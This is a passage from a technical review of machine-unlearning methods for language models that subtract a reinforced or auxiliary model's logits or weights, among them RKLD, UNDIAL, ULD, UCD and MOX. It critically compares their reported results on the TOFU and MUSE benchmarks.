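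The other reason lies in the algorithm. The difference it subtracts includes the effect of the names as well as the effect of reinforcement. Setting α to zero removes both. To isolate the reinforced model's contribution, Eldan and Russinovich would have had to keep the subtraction and put the base model in the reinforced model's place, with x again the original text and x′ the altered one:

v_generic = v_base(x′) − α ReLU(v_base(x) − v_base(x′))

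This version would still penalise "Ron" wherever the original names make that word more likely, and it needs no extra training run. The paper doesn't report testing it, so some of the improvement, and conceivably most of it, may come from the subtraction rather than reinforcement.

### Evidence from later reconstructions

Liu and colleagues interpret the ablation as showing that name replacement causes most of the forgetting, and they give this as a reason for leaving the reinforced model out of their reconstruction. On TOFU's 10% set, that reconstruction did not reach a forget quality above 0.05. Their improved version, which also uses one substitute name and no reinforced model, was one of the two best methods they tested. The plain reconstruction therefore did poorly at least partly because of how it handled names, and this could be fixed without adding a reinforced model.

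In MUSE, Lee and colleagues tested the reinforced model without name replacement. On the Harry Potter books, verbatim memory fell from 99.8 to 18.0, close to the retrained model's 14.3, so the model had largely stopped reciting the text. Factual memory, measured by questions about the books, fell only from 59.4 to 55.7, compared with 28.9 for the retrained model, and the 95% confidence intervals before and after unlearning overlap widely.

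On the news articles, factual memory fell from 63.9 to 21.2, below the retrained model's 33.1. But the score for facts the model should have kept also fell, from 55.2 to 28.3. Lee and colleagues chose a blend strength of 4 for the news and 256 for the books. The large value for the books makes sense if reinforcement could change little in a starting model that already recited them almost perfectly.

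These figures are consistent with the 2023 finding that the reinforced model is weak by itself, but Lee and colleagues' procedure differs from the original in ways other than omitting name replacement.

### Leaks and limits

Eldan and Russinovich found a few leaks themselves. When they asked for famous fictional schools, the unlearned model listed "Hogwarts School for Magic", which it placed in a "Harry Hex" series by Sarah Pinborough. The model could still produce the name Hogwarts, though the name's link to Harry Potter was damaged. When they asked for the wizarding world's insult for people with non-magical parents, the model answered "Mudblood", as the original model did.

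Eldan and Russinovich point out that someone could learn the leaked facts from Wikipedia without reading the books. They had no access to Llama2's training data, and their own training text did not cover subjects outside the books, such as merchandise and the theme park. They suspect that this gap caused the leaks. The explanation is not very convincing for "Mudblood", which appears in the novels and so was in the text they used for unlearning. It is also hard to reconcile with Microsoft's claim that unlearning erased almost all of the released model's knowledge of the series, including what came from Wikipedia, although Microsoft also warns users to expect "a few minor leaks".

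Eldan and Russinovich acknowledge that prompting a model may miss knowledge that a more determined attacker could extract, for instance by examining the probabilities of unlikely tokens. Their published probability tables would reveal little of this knowledge. "Magic" has a probability of 0.0000 after "Harry Potter studies" at step 120, but the tables contain no values between zero and about 0.007, so the zeros probably stand for anything below a cutoff.

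Eldan and Russinovich expect that the technique would need adapting for non-fiction, and the ablation makes their doubts look more serious. Name replacement accounted for most of the forgetting, but a textbook would have fewer names to replace. The method would then rely more on the reinforced model, which achieved little alone on Harry Potter.

Eldan and Russinovich considered their own evaluation limited, so they released the model and invited others to "try to recover the erased knowledge". They compared the task to jailbreaking, the search for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. According to the subtitle of one reply, *The Boy Who Survived* (2024), removing Harry Potter from a language model is "harder than reported".

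## How have later methods combined the models' outputs?

Later researchers dropped Eldan and Russinovich's dictionary of substitute names. Some still fine-tune the model on an adjusted target. Others leave its weights unchanged and correct its logits each time it generates a token. They avoid training the large model this way, but must run other models beside it.

### Training on a target from a reinforced model

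In *RKLD*, Wang, Zi and colleagues (2024) used the same ReLU formula as Eldan and Russinovich, which lowers every logit that grew during reinforcement, but ran both models on the same unaltered text. They set α to 8 and trained the base model to reproduce all the target probabilities, not just the top token. Training one model to match another's probabilities is called distillation.

Wang and colleagues tried generating text directly from the target on TOFU, without training a model on it. This did poorly on both forget quality and model utility, and was especially weak on paraphrased answers, which the forget-quality score relies on. They suspect that the base model had already learned the answers so thoroughly that training on them again taught it little that generalised. It is less clear why a model trained on this target should forget better than the target itself.

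Much depended on how they measured the mismatch between the model and its target. The usual measure in distillation is the forward KL divergence, and they used the reverse:

forward: Σ p_target log(p_target / p_model)

reverse: Σ p_model log(p_model / p_target)

The forward divergence is large when the model gives a low probability to a token that is likely under the target, while the reverse divergence is large when the model gives a high probability to a token that is very unlikely under the target, which is the error that matters in unlearning. Suppose the forbidden answer has a probability of 0.0001 under the target and 0.25 under the model, and all other answers are grouped as one outcome. The forward divergence is then about 0.29 and the reverse about 1.74. If the target's probability fell to 0.00000001, the forward divergence would hardly change, but the reverse would rise to about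 4.

Wang and colleagues give another reason to avoid the forward divergence. When the subtraction removes a token that had nearly all the probability, the softmax spreads that probability over the remaining tokens, so a token with almost no support in the base model can become the most likely one. Training with the forward divergence would strongly push the model to reproduce this artefact.

In their tests on Llama2-7b-chat, the reverse version reached a forget quality of 0.97, 0.79 and 0.52 on TOFU's 1%, 5% and 10% sets. The forward version scored 0.48 on the 1% set and below 0.0001 on the other two. On the 10% set, it still gave the true answers an average probability of 0.26, compared with 0.04 for the reverse version. Both divergences are zero only when the model matches its target exactly. Training stops well short of that, so the choice of divergence affects the result.

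The bounded method of Zhang and colleagues came close on the 5% set, with a forget quality of 0.63, but its model utility was 0.34, compared with 0.56 for RKLD. RKLD therefore shows that a reinforced model can guide forgetting without name replacement, at least for facts that a model learned recently in fine-tuning. The scores are somewhat inflated, though, because Wang and colleagues report each method at the epoch where its forget quality first peaked, and finding that epoch requires a retrained model for comparison.

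One of their examples also hints at over-forgetting. TOFU's fictitious author Hina Ameen was born in Karachi. Given the start of a sentence about her birthplace, the unlearned model's five likeliest answers were Lahore, Islamabad, Multan, Faisalabad and Abbottabad. All are in Pakistan, so the model was still guessing from her name or from what it had learned about her. But a model guessing Pakistani cities would probably include Karachi, the largest, so its absence could tell an attentive reader what the developers had removed.

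### Lowering the correct token directly

A reinforced model takes extra training, and it is also a liability. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *UNDIAL*, point out that anyone who obtained it would have a model containing exactly the data that the developers meant to erase. Their method does without one. It takes the base model's logits and lowers only the token that comes next in the forget text:

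v_target = v_base − γ e_correct

Here e_correct is 1 for that token and 0 for every other, and γ sets the strength. Subtracting γ divides the token's odds by e^γ, or by about 20 when γ is 3. The target stays fixed during training, so training has a definite end point, unlike gradient ascent.

The method loses the information about which tokens belong to the unwanted content. In the earlier example of Harry Potter returning to class, the base model gave "Ron" a logit of 5 and "Hermione" 4.5. With γ = 5, "Ron" falls to 0 and "Hermione" becomes the top prediction. The ReLU formula lowered both names because reinforcement had raised both. Dong and colleagues describe the aim as steering the model to its second choice, which is harmless only if the second choice doesn't come from the same book.

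UNDIAL also penalises ordinary words. If the next word in the novel is "the", it lowers the probability of "the", even though a model that had never read the novel might well predict it. A variant, Focused UNDIAL, uses a standard language parser to find nouns and named entities and trains only on those, which gave a better trade-off between forgetting and text quality. Selecting words this way is a rough substitute for the reinforced model's signal, since many nouns have nothing to do with the content to be forgotten.

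Dong and colleagues compared UNDIAL with subtracting a reinforced model's logits during generation. They used the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo and 15,000 passages that models in its family are known to recite. The table gives extraction likelihood, which measures how much of a passage the model reproduces in overlapping three-token sequences, and MAUVE, which measures how closely generated text resembles human text. Perplexity is lower when the text is more predictable.

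| | Extraction likelihood | MAUVE | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.202 | 0.718 | 17.2 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 3 | 0.111 | 0.674 | 32.6 |
| Subtraction, strength 0.25 | 0.089 | 0.333 | 52.2 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 10 | 0.019 | 0.450 | 65.6 |
| Subtraction, strength 0.5 | 0.017 | 0.172 | 158.2 |

At similar levels of extraction, UNDIAL produced much better text than the subtraction. The improvement may not come from dropping the reinforced model, because UNDIAL also trains the base model on its target, which the subtraction does not do. RKLD also improved greatly when the model was trained on its target. The table also shows that strong unlearning with UNDIAL did real harm to the text. This harm barely affected the average score on six multiple-choice benchmarks, which was 0.503 for the original model and 0.499 at γ = 10. That is a reason to be wary of the benchmark scores in the Harry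 Potter experiments.

A fixed γ also treats a token that the model is sure of in the same way as one it barely considers. Vasilev, Herold and colleagues (2025), in *Unilogit*, instead choose the reduction so that the correct token always ends up with a probability of 1/|V|, where |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The other logits stay as they are, and the correct token's logit becomes

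v_target(correct) = log [ Σ exp(v_s) / (|V| − 1) ]

with the sum running over all the other tokens. If p is the correct token's current probability, this is the same as setting γ to log(p / (1 − p)) + log(|V| − 1). For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the reduction is about 15 when p is 0.99 and 5.8 when p is 0.01. There is no strength left to tune. Vasilev and colleagues also recompute the target from the current model at every step, on the theory that the model is moving closer to the retrained one and so gives a better estimate of it, and they use the reverse KL divergence.

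The value 1/|V| is meant to represent complete uncertainty, but even readers new to a novel have some idea of which words are likely to come next. A probability of about 0.00003 for a word like "the" is far lower than a retrained model would give. Vasilev and colleagues acknowledge that treating all tokens alike may not be ideal.

Even so, in the reported measurements on 100 samples from the MUSE news articles, with Llama 2 7B, Unilogit's final predictions were closer to the retrained model's than those of UNDIAL or of Zhang and colleagues' method. UNDIAL's targets were no closer to the retrained model's predictions than the original model's predictions were. A model that matched those targets perfectly would therefore be no more like the retrained model overall than the original was, though it might still have stopped reciting the text.

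On the same benchmark, RKLD with an added retain term forgot much less than Unilogit at a similar level of retained knowledge. Vasilev and colleagues varied Unilogit's learning rate but ran RKLD at only one, so RKLD may do better than this comparison suggests. They also tested unlearning of famous people on Llama 3.1 8B, without any retain data. Unilogit again had the best trade-off, but plain gradient ascent was close behind as long as it had not gone too far.

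### Correcting the logits during generation

Three other methods never train the large model. At each step of generation they run it together with one or two smaller models, combine the logits, and pick the next token from the result. In one notation, they are:

- ULD: v = v_large − α v_assistant
- Offset unlearning: v = v_large + α (v_after − v_before)
- UCD: v = v_large − α (v_with − v_without)

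ULD (Unlearning from Logit Difference), from *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, uses a small assistant model that has learned the forget set and little else. Offset unlearning, from *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), compares a small model before and after unlearning. Unlearning via Contrastive Decoding, from *UCD* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson, 2025), compares a small model trained with the forget data to one trained without it. Its formula uses log-probabilities instead of logits, which gives the same predictions.

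Take the prompt "Hina Ameen was born in the city of", with three possible next tokens, invented logits and α = 1.

| | Karachi | Lahore | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| ULD: assistant | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| **ULD: result** | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Offset: small model before | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Offset: small model after | −1 | 5 | 3 |
| **Offset: result** | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| UCD: small model with the data | 7 | 5 | 3 |
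| UCD: small model without the data | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| **UCD: result** | 6 | 6 | 3 |

The large model gives Karachi a probability of 95%. ULD and offset unlearning both lower this to 11%. The two probabilities match because the methods' results differ by the same amount, 1, in every column. UCD lowers it to 49%, since the forget data raised Karachi by only 3 in the small model.

Unlike the other two methods, ULD subtracts a whole model instead of the difference between two, so any knowledge the assistant has is removed from the result. Suppose that for the prompt "The capital of France is", the large model gives Paris a score of 9 and two other cities 2 each. An assistant with ordinary knowledge of geography might give Paris 8 and the others 1. Subtracting would leave all three at 1, and the combined model would no longer favor Paris. In offset unlearning and UCD, both small models have this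 knowledge, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other, whereas ULD has to remove it from the assistant by training.

### An assistant that knows only the forget set

The assistant in ULD consists of the first 8 of Llama 2's 32 layers, plus the final layer that turns the model's internal state into logits. These original weights stay frozen, and training changes only small added matrices (a technique called LoRA) with about 20 million parameters in all. The loss combines the ordinary loss on the forget set with a term that favors giving every token the same probability on the retain set, because subtracting equal logits leaves the base model's probabilities unchanged.

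Both parts of the loss have a lower bound, so this training can't diverge as gradient ascent does. A conventional method must also use a small sample of retain data to preserve the rest of the model's knowledge, whereas the assistant only has to be uninformative outside the forget set. The paper argues that this behavior generalizes easily to topics the sample doesn't cover.

On TOFU with Llama2-chat-7B, ULD reached a forget quality of 0.99, 0.73 and 0.48 on the three forget sets, and model utility stayed at the original 0.62. The paper describes this as no loss of utility, but it also measured the overlap between the model's answers and the true ones for retained authors, which fell from 98.2 to 85.9 with the largest forget set. As with RKLD, the scores come from the epoch with the best forget quality. Each training epoch took less than a third of the time it took with Zhang and colleagues'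 method.

These results depended heavily on paraphrases. The assistant trained on the original forget set and reworded versions of it, and it learned to be uninformative about false versions of the same facts. Without the paraphrases, forget quality on the 10% set fell from 0.52 to about 10⁻⁹. This fits Wang and colleagues' explanation that their unaided target failed because a model trained on one wording may learn mainly that wording, so subtracting the model leaves the fact available in other words.

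In a second experiment, ULD removed Harry Potter passages from Mistral-7B-instruct after one epoch of fine-tuning on them. The overlap between the model's continuations and the true text fell from 17.0 to 4.6, below the 9.0 measured before fine-tuning, while perplexity on unrelated text rose only from 9.81 to 9.95. The paper interprets the lower overlap as a sign of effective unlearning, but it might equally be over-forgetting. Mistral had perhaps learned some of the books in pretraining, in which case a model that had never seen them would probably score below 9.0. No model was retrained without the books to check this.

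### A small model that learns to forget

Offset unlearning starts with two identical copies of a small model, so at first their difference is zero and the large model's predictions don't change. Training then alters one copy, using a loss on the combined prediction of all three models, so that copy learns the correction the large model needs. In principle, the small model doesn't need to have learned the fact, as in the table above, where its predictions favored Lahore from the start.

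Offset unlearning can use any unlearning loss, including gradient ascent, in which case its loss likewise has no lower bound. The method is at the edge of this family because it doesn't train any model to reproduce the content better. It still subtracts one model's outputs from another's, but uses the untouched copy in place of the reinforced model.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues corrected Llama2-13b-chat with a pair of 7B models and asked it to forget 10 of TOFU's 200 authors. They tuned each method's learning rate until its answers about the forgotten authors overlapped with the true ones about as much as a retrained model's did, at a score near 39. With gradient ascent as the loss, the methods differed in where the damage fell:

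| Overlap with the true answers | Retrained model | Direct gradient ascent | Offset unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained fictitious authors | 95.8 | 51.2 | 41.0 |
| Real authors | 89.5 | 52.3 | 75.0 |
| World facts | 85.5 | 80.2 | 82.1 |

Offset unlearning protected distant knowledge better but nearby knowledge worse. The score for authors that the model was supposed to keep dropped sharply to 41, nearly as low as the score for those it was supposed to forget. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* also tests offset training on Llama2-chat-7B with three losses, none of which brought forget quality above 0.05 on the 5% or 10% set.

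The strength α can still be adjusted after training. When asked which genre Hina Ameen writes in, the combined model gave the true answer, geology, at α = 0.2 and, with different wording, at 0.5. At 1, the value used in training, it answered mythology. At 2 its sentences began to break down, and at 5 they were gibberish. The useful range of α was narrow, at least in this example.

### When can small models stand in for a large one?

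UCD comes with an argument for why the subtraction should give the right answer. Suppose the two auxiliary models are as large as the main one, that one of them is the main model itself, and that the other is its retrained version. At α = 1 the formula becomes

v = v_large − (v_large − v_retrained) = v_retrained

The result is exactly the retrained model. This has no practical use, because anyone with the retrained model could use it directly, but it shows that the difference between the small models must approximate the difference that the forget data made to the large model.

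It need not be the same size. Suriyakumar and colleagues prove that the method still recovers the retrained model if the two differences are proportional, so that for every token

v_with − v_without = m (v_large − v_retrained)

The right strength is then α = 1/m. In the table above, suppose a retrained large model would give Karachi 5, Lahore 6 and Paris 3. The forget data then raised Karachi by 4 in the large model and by 3 in the small one, and did not change the other cities' values. So m is 0.75 and α should be 4/3, which lowers Karachi from 9 to 5, the retrained model's value.

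Exact proportionality is too much to expect, and Suriyakumar and colleagues also consider a looser condition. Among the tokens that the forget data made more likely, the ratio of the small difference to the large one may vary between two limits, c₁ and c₂. They recommend an α between 1/c₂, which never overcorrects but may be too weak, and 1/c₁, which is always strong enough but may overcorrect. If the ratio varies between 0.5 and 1, α = 1 could leave up to half of the unwanted increase in place, and α = 2 could remove up to twice as much as it should. When the range is wide, no α works well for all tokens. The ratio might also vary from prompt to prompt, and a fixed α can't adjust for that.

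In the main experiment, Llama2-7B models corrected a Llama2-13B model that had learned the MUSE news articles. The last two rows use Zhang and colleagues' method with a retain term. The first of these uses the method alone, and the second uses it to replace the small model that never saw the forget data.

| | Verbatim memory | Factual memory | Retained knowledge | Privacy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
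| Retrained model | 21.0 | 38.1 | 46.2 | 0 |
| UCD, α = 0.5 | 26.9 | 41.0 | 45.7 | −99.9 |
| UCD, α = 1 | 20.5 | 36.4 | 43.9 | 9.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 1.0 | 28.8 | 34.3 | 64.6 |
| UCD with a substitute clean model | 1.4 | 25.5 | 28.1 | 63.9 |

At α = 1, UCD came very close to the retrained model on every measure. That value would be right if the articles had affected the 7B and 13B models about equally, which is plausible for such similar models. At α = 0.5, the memory scores were fairly close to the retrained model's, but the leakage score was near its worst value, so an outsider could still have told with near certainty that the articles had been in the training data.

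UCD seems to depend heavily on the small model trained without the forget data. When Suriyakumar and colleagues replaced it with a model that had only approximately unlearned the data, UCD did no better than the substitute alone and retained less. A clipped version of the formula, which only lowers tokens' scores, did better with this substitute and kept 39.3 points of retained knowledge. They left out the Harry Potter part of MUSE because getting a small model truly free of that content would have required pretraining a Llama2 model from scratch. UCD is therefore hardest to apply when the content was learned in pretraining.

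They also used 13B models to correct Llama2-70B on TOFU's 10% set. The combined model came close to the retrained one in forgetting and beat it in utility, by roughly 62% to 45%. They attribute the higher utility to contrastive decoding, which other researchers have found to improve text in general. A simpler explanation may be the small models' training data. According to the method section, one was fine-tuned on the forget set and the other on the retain set. If so, their difference also contains the retained facts, and subtracting it makes those facts more likely. The 70B model had room to improve, since 45% is low for a retrained model on this benchmark. The retrained 7B model in the ULD experiments scored 62%.

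### The cost of leaving the large model unchanged

Adding logits token by token only makes sense if the models share a vocabulary. ULD's models always do, because the assistant is part of the large model. Offset unlearning and UCD need a smaller model with the same vocabulary, such as another member of the same family, and not every large model has one.

Developers also need the large model's logits for the whole vocabulary. Offset unlearning was meant for "black-box" models, whose weights users can't access, but Huang, Zhou and colleagues noted in 2024 that providers of proprietary models such as GPT-4 had begun to restrict access to full logits. A company can still apply these methods to its own model, but its customers often don't have the logits they would need.

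Combining the models' outputs adds computation whenever the system generates text. By parameter count alone, adding two 7B models to a 13B model roughly doubles the computation, while adding two 13B models to a 70B model increases it by about 37%. ULD's assistant adds only about a sixth. Running the models in parallel can reduce the delay but not the total computation. For Llama2-70B, UCD could train its small models on two 48-gigabyte GPUs, while gradient ascent needed eight GPUs with 141 gigabytes each. But for generation, UCD needed four of the larger GPUs, while the model produced by gradient ascent needed one.

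In exchange, one large model can serve many purposes. Huang, Zhou and colleagues suggest keeping a collection of small models, each for a different set of unlearning requests, and attaching whichever an application needs.

They also say that their method protects privacy because nobody has to store sensitive data once unlearning is complete. But the large model's weights are unchanged, so anyone who can run it without the correction gets the original answers. ULD's assistant and UCD's forget-side model add a further risk because both have learned the forget set and must remain in service. Dong and colleagues avoided reinforced models because of this danger. RKLD's reinforced model has also learned the forget set, but its developers can delete it after training.

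Whether an unchanged model is acceptable depends on the purpose. Ren and colleagues, who class these methods as suppression, suggest that suppressing outputs may be enough to filter harmful knowledge, while data protection law may require strong guarantees that the data is gone. Suriyakumar and colleagues warn against presenting UCD as permanent deletion. If a model's weights are public, the correction offers almost no protection because a user can leave it out.

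## Can the reinforced model's weights be subtracted directly?

Developers can also subtract the reinforced model in the weights themselves, which leaves no separate correction for a user to omit. The result is a single model of the original size, and it costs no more to run than before. Once the reinforced model exists, the rest is arithmetic:

θ_forget = θ_base − α (θ_reinforced − θ_base)

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced this subtraction in 2022 in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, where they called it negating a task vector. They wanted to remove skills and habits from a model rather than particular texts.

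### Removing a habit

In their main language experiment, they tried to make GPT-2 Large less toxic. They fine-tuned it on online comments with very high toxicity scores, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. To measure each model's toxicity, they had it continue the phrase "I don't care if this is controversial" a thousand times and ran a toxicity classifier on the continuations.

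| | Toxic texts | Perplexity on Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Reinforced model | 57% | 16.6 |
| Task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | above 10¹⁰ |

The subtraction removed five-sixths of the toxic texts and hardly affected the model's general fluency. Ilharco and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and kept the largest one that raised perplexity by no more than 0.5. In GPT-2 Small, the same procedure reduced toxic texts only from 3.7% to 2.5%. Perplexity rose by only 0.1, so the selected α was probably 1, the largest value tried, and a larger α might have removed more toxic texts.

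Subtraction was also tested on CLIP, a model that classifies images, using eight tasks such as reading traffic signs. In the largest version, average accuracy on the task to be forgotten fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet, a general collection of photographs, fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. Subtracting a random vector of the same size lowered ImageNet accuracy about as much but left accuracy on the target tasks at 60.9%. The forgetting therefore came from the direction of the task vector, not simply from disturbing the weights.

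Some of these edits went too far. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 76.4% to 2.7%, below the roughly 10% expected from random guessing. The edited model still distinguished the digits well enough to get them wrong systematically. Ilharco and colleagues had no retrained model to compare against and treated lower accuracy as better, so they counted over-forgetting as success.

They also found a limitation that matters more for unlearning. The subtraction removed less on tasks where fine-tuning had improved the model less, such as recognising celebrities' faces. They attribute this to a small gain giving a less clear direction of improvement, which makes the opposite direction less clear too. A model that can already recite a book has little room to learn it better, whereas GPT-2 had plenty of room to become more toxic. When fine-tuning brings little improvement, Ilharco and colleagues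 recommend a vector made by gradient ascent, the kind of training the reinforced model was supposed to make unnecessary.

Even the toxicity result may not carry over to newer models. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) repeats the experiment on Llama-2-7B and reports that plain task vectors could not reduce toxicity effectively without harming reasoning and general knowledge. It attributes this to components that the toxicity vector shares with other tasks, which it identifies by comparing the vector with those of seven models fine-tuned on unrelated material, such as physics books and Roman novels. Subtracting only the components unique to the toxicity vector worked much better.

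### Adding a penalty for side effects

Huang and colleagues adapted the subtraction to unlearning in February 2026, under the name MOX, for "model extrapolation". Their formula, (1 + α) θ_base − α θ_reinforced, is the 2022 one with its terms rearranged. What they changed is how they train the reinforced model. Their loss has two parts:

loss = (prediction loss on the forget set) + KL(base ‖ reinforced) on the retain set

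The first part is ordinary training on the content to be forgotten. The second is zero when the reinforced model makes the same predictions as the base model on the retain set, and grows as their predictions diverge. The aim is a reinforced model that differs from the base model only in how well it has learned the forget set, so that subtracting the difference removes little else. An alternative version replaces the ordinary loss with that of Zhang and colleagues, with its sign reversed so that it rewards memorising.

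The penalty applies only to the reinforced model, but the finished model lies on the opposite side of the base model, up to eight times as far from it as the reinforced model is. If a weight change doesn't affect the model's outputs on the retain set, reversing it won't either, provided that outputs change in proportion to weights, which is only approximately true.

There are two further variants. The momentum variant computes an extrapolated model repeatedly during training and keeps a running average:

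average_t = η θ_forget,t + (1 − η) average_(t−1)

With η = 0.675, the latest model has about 68% of the weight, the one before it 22%, and the one before that 7%. Because the extrapolation formula is linear, the result is the same as extrapolating once from an average of successive versions of the reinforced model. Huang and colleagues leave to future work the question of why averaging helps.

The targeted variant is for developers who want the model to give a particular reply, such as "I don't know the answer". Extrapolation reverses what the reinforced model has learned, so that model has to get worse at giving the reply. Huang and colleagues therefore subtract the loss on the reply from the training loss, which amounts to gradient ascent on it. They argue that this is harmless because the base model never learned this reply in its earlier training. That may be true, but the subtracted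 term still has no lower limit, which was the main fault of gradient ascent.

### A narrow pass on TOFU

The table shows some of their results for Llama-2-7B on TOFU after ten epochs of training. The last two columns measure how much the model's answers overlap with the true ones.

| | Forget quality | Model utility | Overlap, forgotten authors | Overlap, retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0000 | 0.635 | 0.985 | 0.983 |
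| Retrained model | 1.0000 | 0.627 | 0.408 | 0.983 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0143 | 0.633 | 0.486 | 0.901 |
| Plain task vector | 0.0069 | 0.634 | 0.451 | 0.981 |
| MOX, α = 0.5 | 0.0146 | 0.631 | 0.481 | 0.981 |
| MOX, α = 1 | 0.0182 | 0.636 | 0.473 | 0.979 |
| MOX, α = 2 | 0.0256 | 0.641 | 0.456 | 0.970 |
| MOX, α = 4 | 0.0625 | 0.650 | 0.470 | 0.965 |
| MOX, α = 8 | 0.0319 | 0.642 | 0.466 | 0.902 |
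| MOX, targeted | 0.0677 | 0.641 | 0.479 | 0.971 |
| MOX, momentum | 0.0680 | 0.653 | 0.441 | 0.980 |

MOX preserved knowledge of the retained authors well up to α = 4, clearly better than gradient ascent did, but its forgetting is less impressive. Forget quality is a p-value, so 0.0625 means the test only just failed to distinguish the unlearned model from the retrained one at the usual threshold of 0.05. At α = 8 the score drops to 0.0319, and the test distinguishes them again. Three other methods in the full comparison, which train the model to give a different answer or combine several losses, each scored 0.0541.

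The difference between 0.0541 and 0.0625 is probably too small to mean anything. Huang and colleagues don't give the size of the forget set for this table, but several of the scores match what the test produces for the 40 questions of TOFU's 1% set. With 40 questions per model, the largest gap between the two distributions must be a whole number of fortieths, so only certain p-values are possible. Those near the threshold are 0.029, 0.054 and 0.097, for gaps of 13, 12 and 11 fortieths respectively. MOX's lead over the three other methods is therefore smaller than the change in p-value from shifting the gap by one question. A single test could not produce 0.0625, so that figure may be an average over several runs.

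On the 1% set, RKLD and ULD scored 0.97 and 0.99 in their own papers. Those scores came from the epoch with the best forget quality, whereas Huang and colleagues used the last epoch, which is a stricter and more realistic test. But the choice of epoch seems unlikely to explain such a large gap in scores.

The table also provides little evidence against gradient ascent, which kept a model utility of 0.633. In a separate run on the 5% set, Huang and colleagues found that gradient ascent collapsed but plain task vectors did not. Subtraction can therefore avoid collapse without the penalty.

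### Too much forgetting on MUSE

MOX's results look far stronger on the MUSE news articles, again with Llama-2-7B:

| | Verbatim memory | Factual memory | Retained knowledge | Privacy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | −99.8 |
| Retrained model | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 0.0 |
| Plain task vector | 57.2 | 66.2 | 55.8 | −99.8 |
| MOX, α = 0.5 | 36.5 | 38.6 | 56.2 | −93.1 |
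| MOX, α = 1 | 27.7 | 29.4 | 55.6 | −58.8 |
| MOX, α = 2 | 18.2 | 19.8 | 55.2 | −32.0 |
| MOX, α = 4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 54.9 | −19.8 |
| MOX, α = 8 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 49.5 | 35.8 |
| MOX, momentum | 0.2 | 0.8 | 54.8 | −18.4 |
| MOX, targeted | 0.2 | 1.5 | 53.6 | 26.0 |

Plain task vectors barely changed the verbatim memory score, while MOX at α = 4 reduced it to 1.2 and preserved nearly all the knowledge meant to be retained. Huang and colleagues treat lower as better for both memory scores.

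It forgot far too much by the standard of the retrained model, scoring 1.2 against 20.8. A score that low is hard to get with ordinary English prose, which suggests that this model was producing something else when prompted with these articles, perhaps very short or broken text.

The factual score supports the same conclusion. *MUSE* prompted GPT-4 to write questions that common knowledge alone could not answer, with short phrases copied from the articles as the answers. The retrained model still scored 33.1, presumably because names and places can often be guessed from the question. A model that scores 1.6 has lost the ability to make reasonable guesses as well as the facts.

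Privacy leakage also falls outside Huang and colleagues' target range of −5 to 5 in every MOX variant. At α = 4, the score of −19.8 means the model still shows more signs of having been trained on the articles than it should, even though it can no longer reproduce them or answer questions about them.

Choosing a better α would not solve this. If the scores change steadily between the tested values, factual memory matches the retrained model's at an α of about 0.8, verbatim memory at about 1.7 and privacy leakage at about 5.4. At 5.4, both memory scores would be close to 1. No single α therefore seems to reproduce the retrained model, so a developer has to decide which kind of forgetting matters most. An α between 1 and 2 would make what the model writes more like the retrained model's output, but an outsider could still tell fairly easily that it had seen the articles.

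### Where does the improvement come from?

MOX and plain task vectors use the same formula, so the gap between their verbatim scores, 57.2 versus 1.2, must come from the size of α, the training of the reinforced model, or both. Huang and colleagues attribute the better forgetting to a more flexible choice of α, and they credit the penalty with preserving the model's other abilities.

In their results on MUSE, raising α from 0.5 to 4 lowered verbatim memory from 36.5 to 1.2. The 2022 method could also use a larger α, but Ilharco and colleagues only searched up to 1, and Huang and colleagues don't state which value they used for the task-vector rows. The task-vector row for MUSE may not come from a new experiment, because the Harry Potter method's scores in the same table are identical to those in the original *MUSE* paper.

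Comparing α between papers can also mislead, because the subtraction depends on α multiplied by the length of the task vector. That length depends on how long and how fast the reinforced model trained. If one reinforced model has moved four times as far from the base model as another in the same direction, α = 1 for the first gives the same result as α = 4 for the second. MOX already lowered verbatim memory to 27.7 at α = 1. The comparison with task vectors would need reinforced models equally far from the base model to show whether the penalty contributed to this drop.

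The only direct evidence on the penalty is an ablation on TOFU, and there its effect was small:

| | Overlap, forgotten authors | Probability of true answers, forgotten authors | Overlap, retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Ordinary loss and penalty | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Reversed bounded loss | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Reversed bounded loss and penalty | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

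The penalty improved every score in this table, but by no more than 0.03, and the ablation doesn't include forget quality. In the same ablation, the unlearned models still gave a high probability to the true answers about forgotten authors. Huang and colleagues report no such ablation on MUSE, where MOX's advantage over task vectors was largest.

Rezaei and colleagues provide indirect evidence that the task-vector scores Huang and colleagues report are unusually poor. They tuned task vectors on the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, using α up to 3 and adding back a second vector trained on retained authors. Forget quality reached 0.27 on TOFU's 1% set and 0.86 on the 10% set. On the Harry Potter books in MUSE, with OLMo-2-7B, a task vector reduced verbatim memory from 0.49 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly below the retrained model's 0.17.

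Plain subtraction can make a model forget a great deal, but in these tests it also badly damaged the knowledge the model was meant to keep. In the 10% test, a judge found that the model kept only 46% of its answers about retained authors. On the books, retained knowledge fell from 0.62 to 0.48. MOX's penalty is meant to prevent this kind of damage. MOX's retained scores are good enough to suggest that the penalty may help, but the ablation does not establish by how much.

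### What the theorem proves

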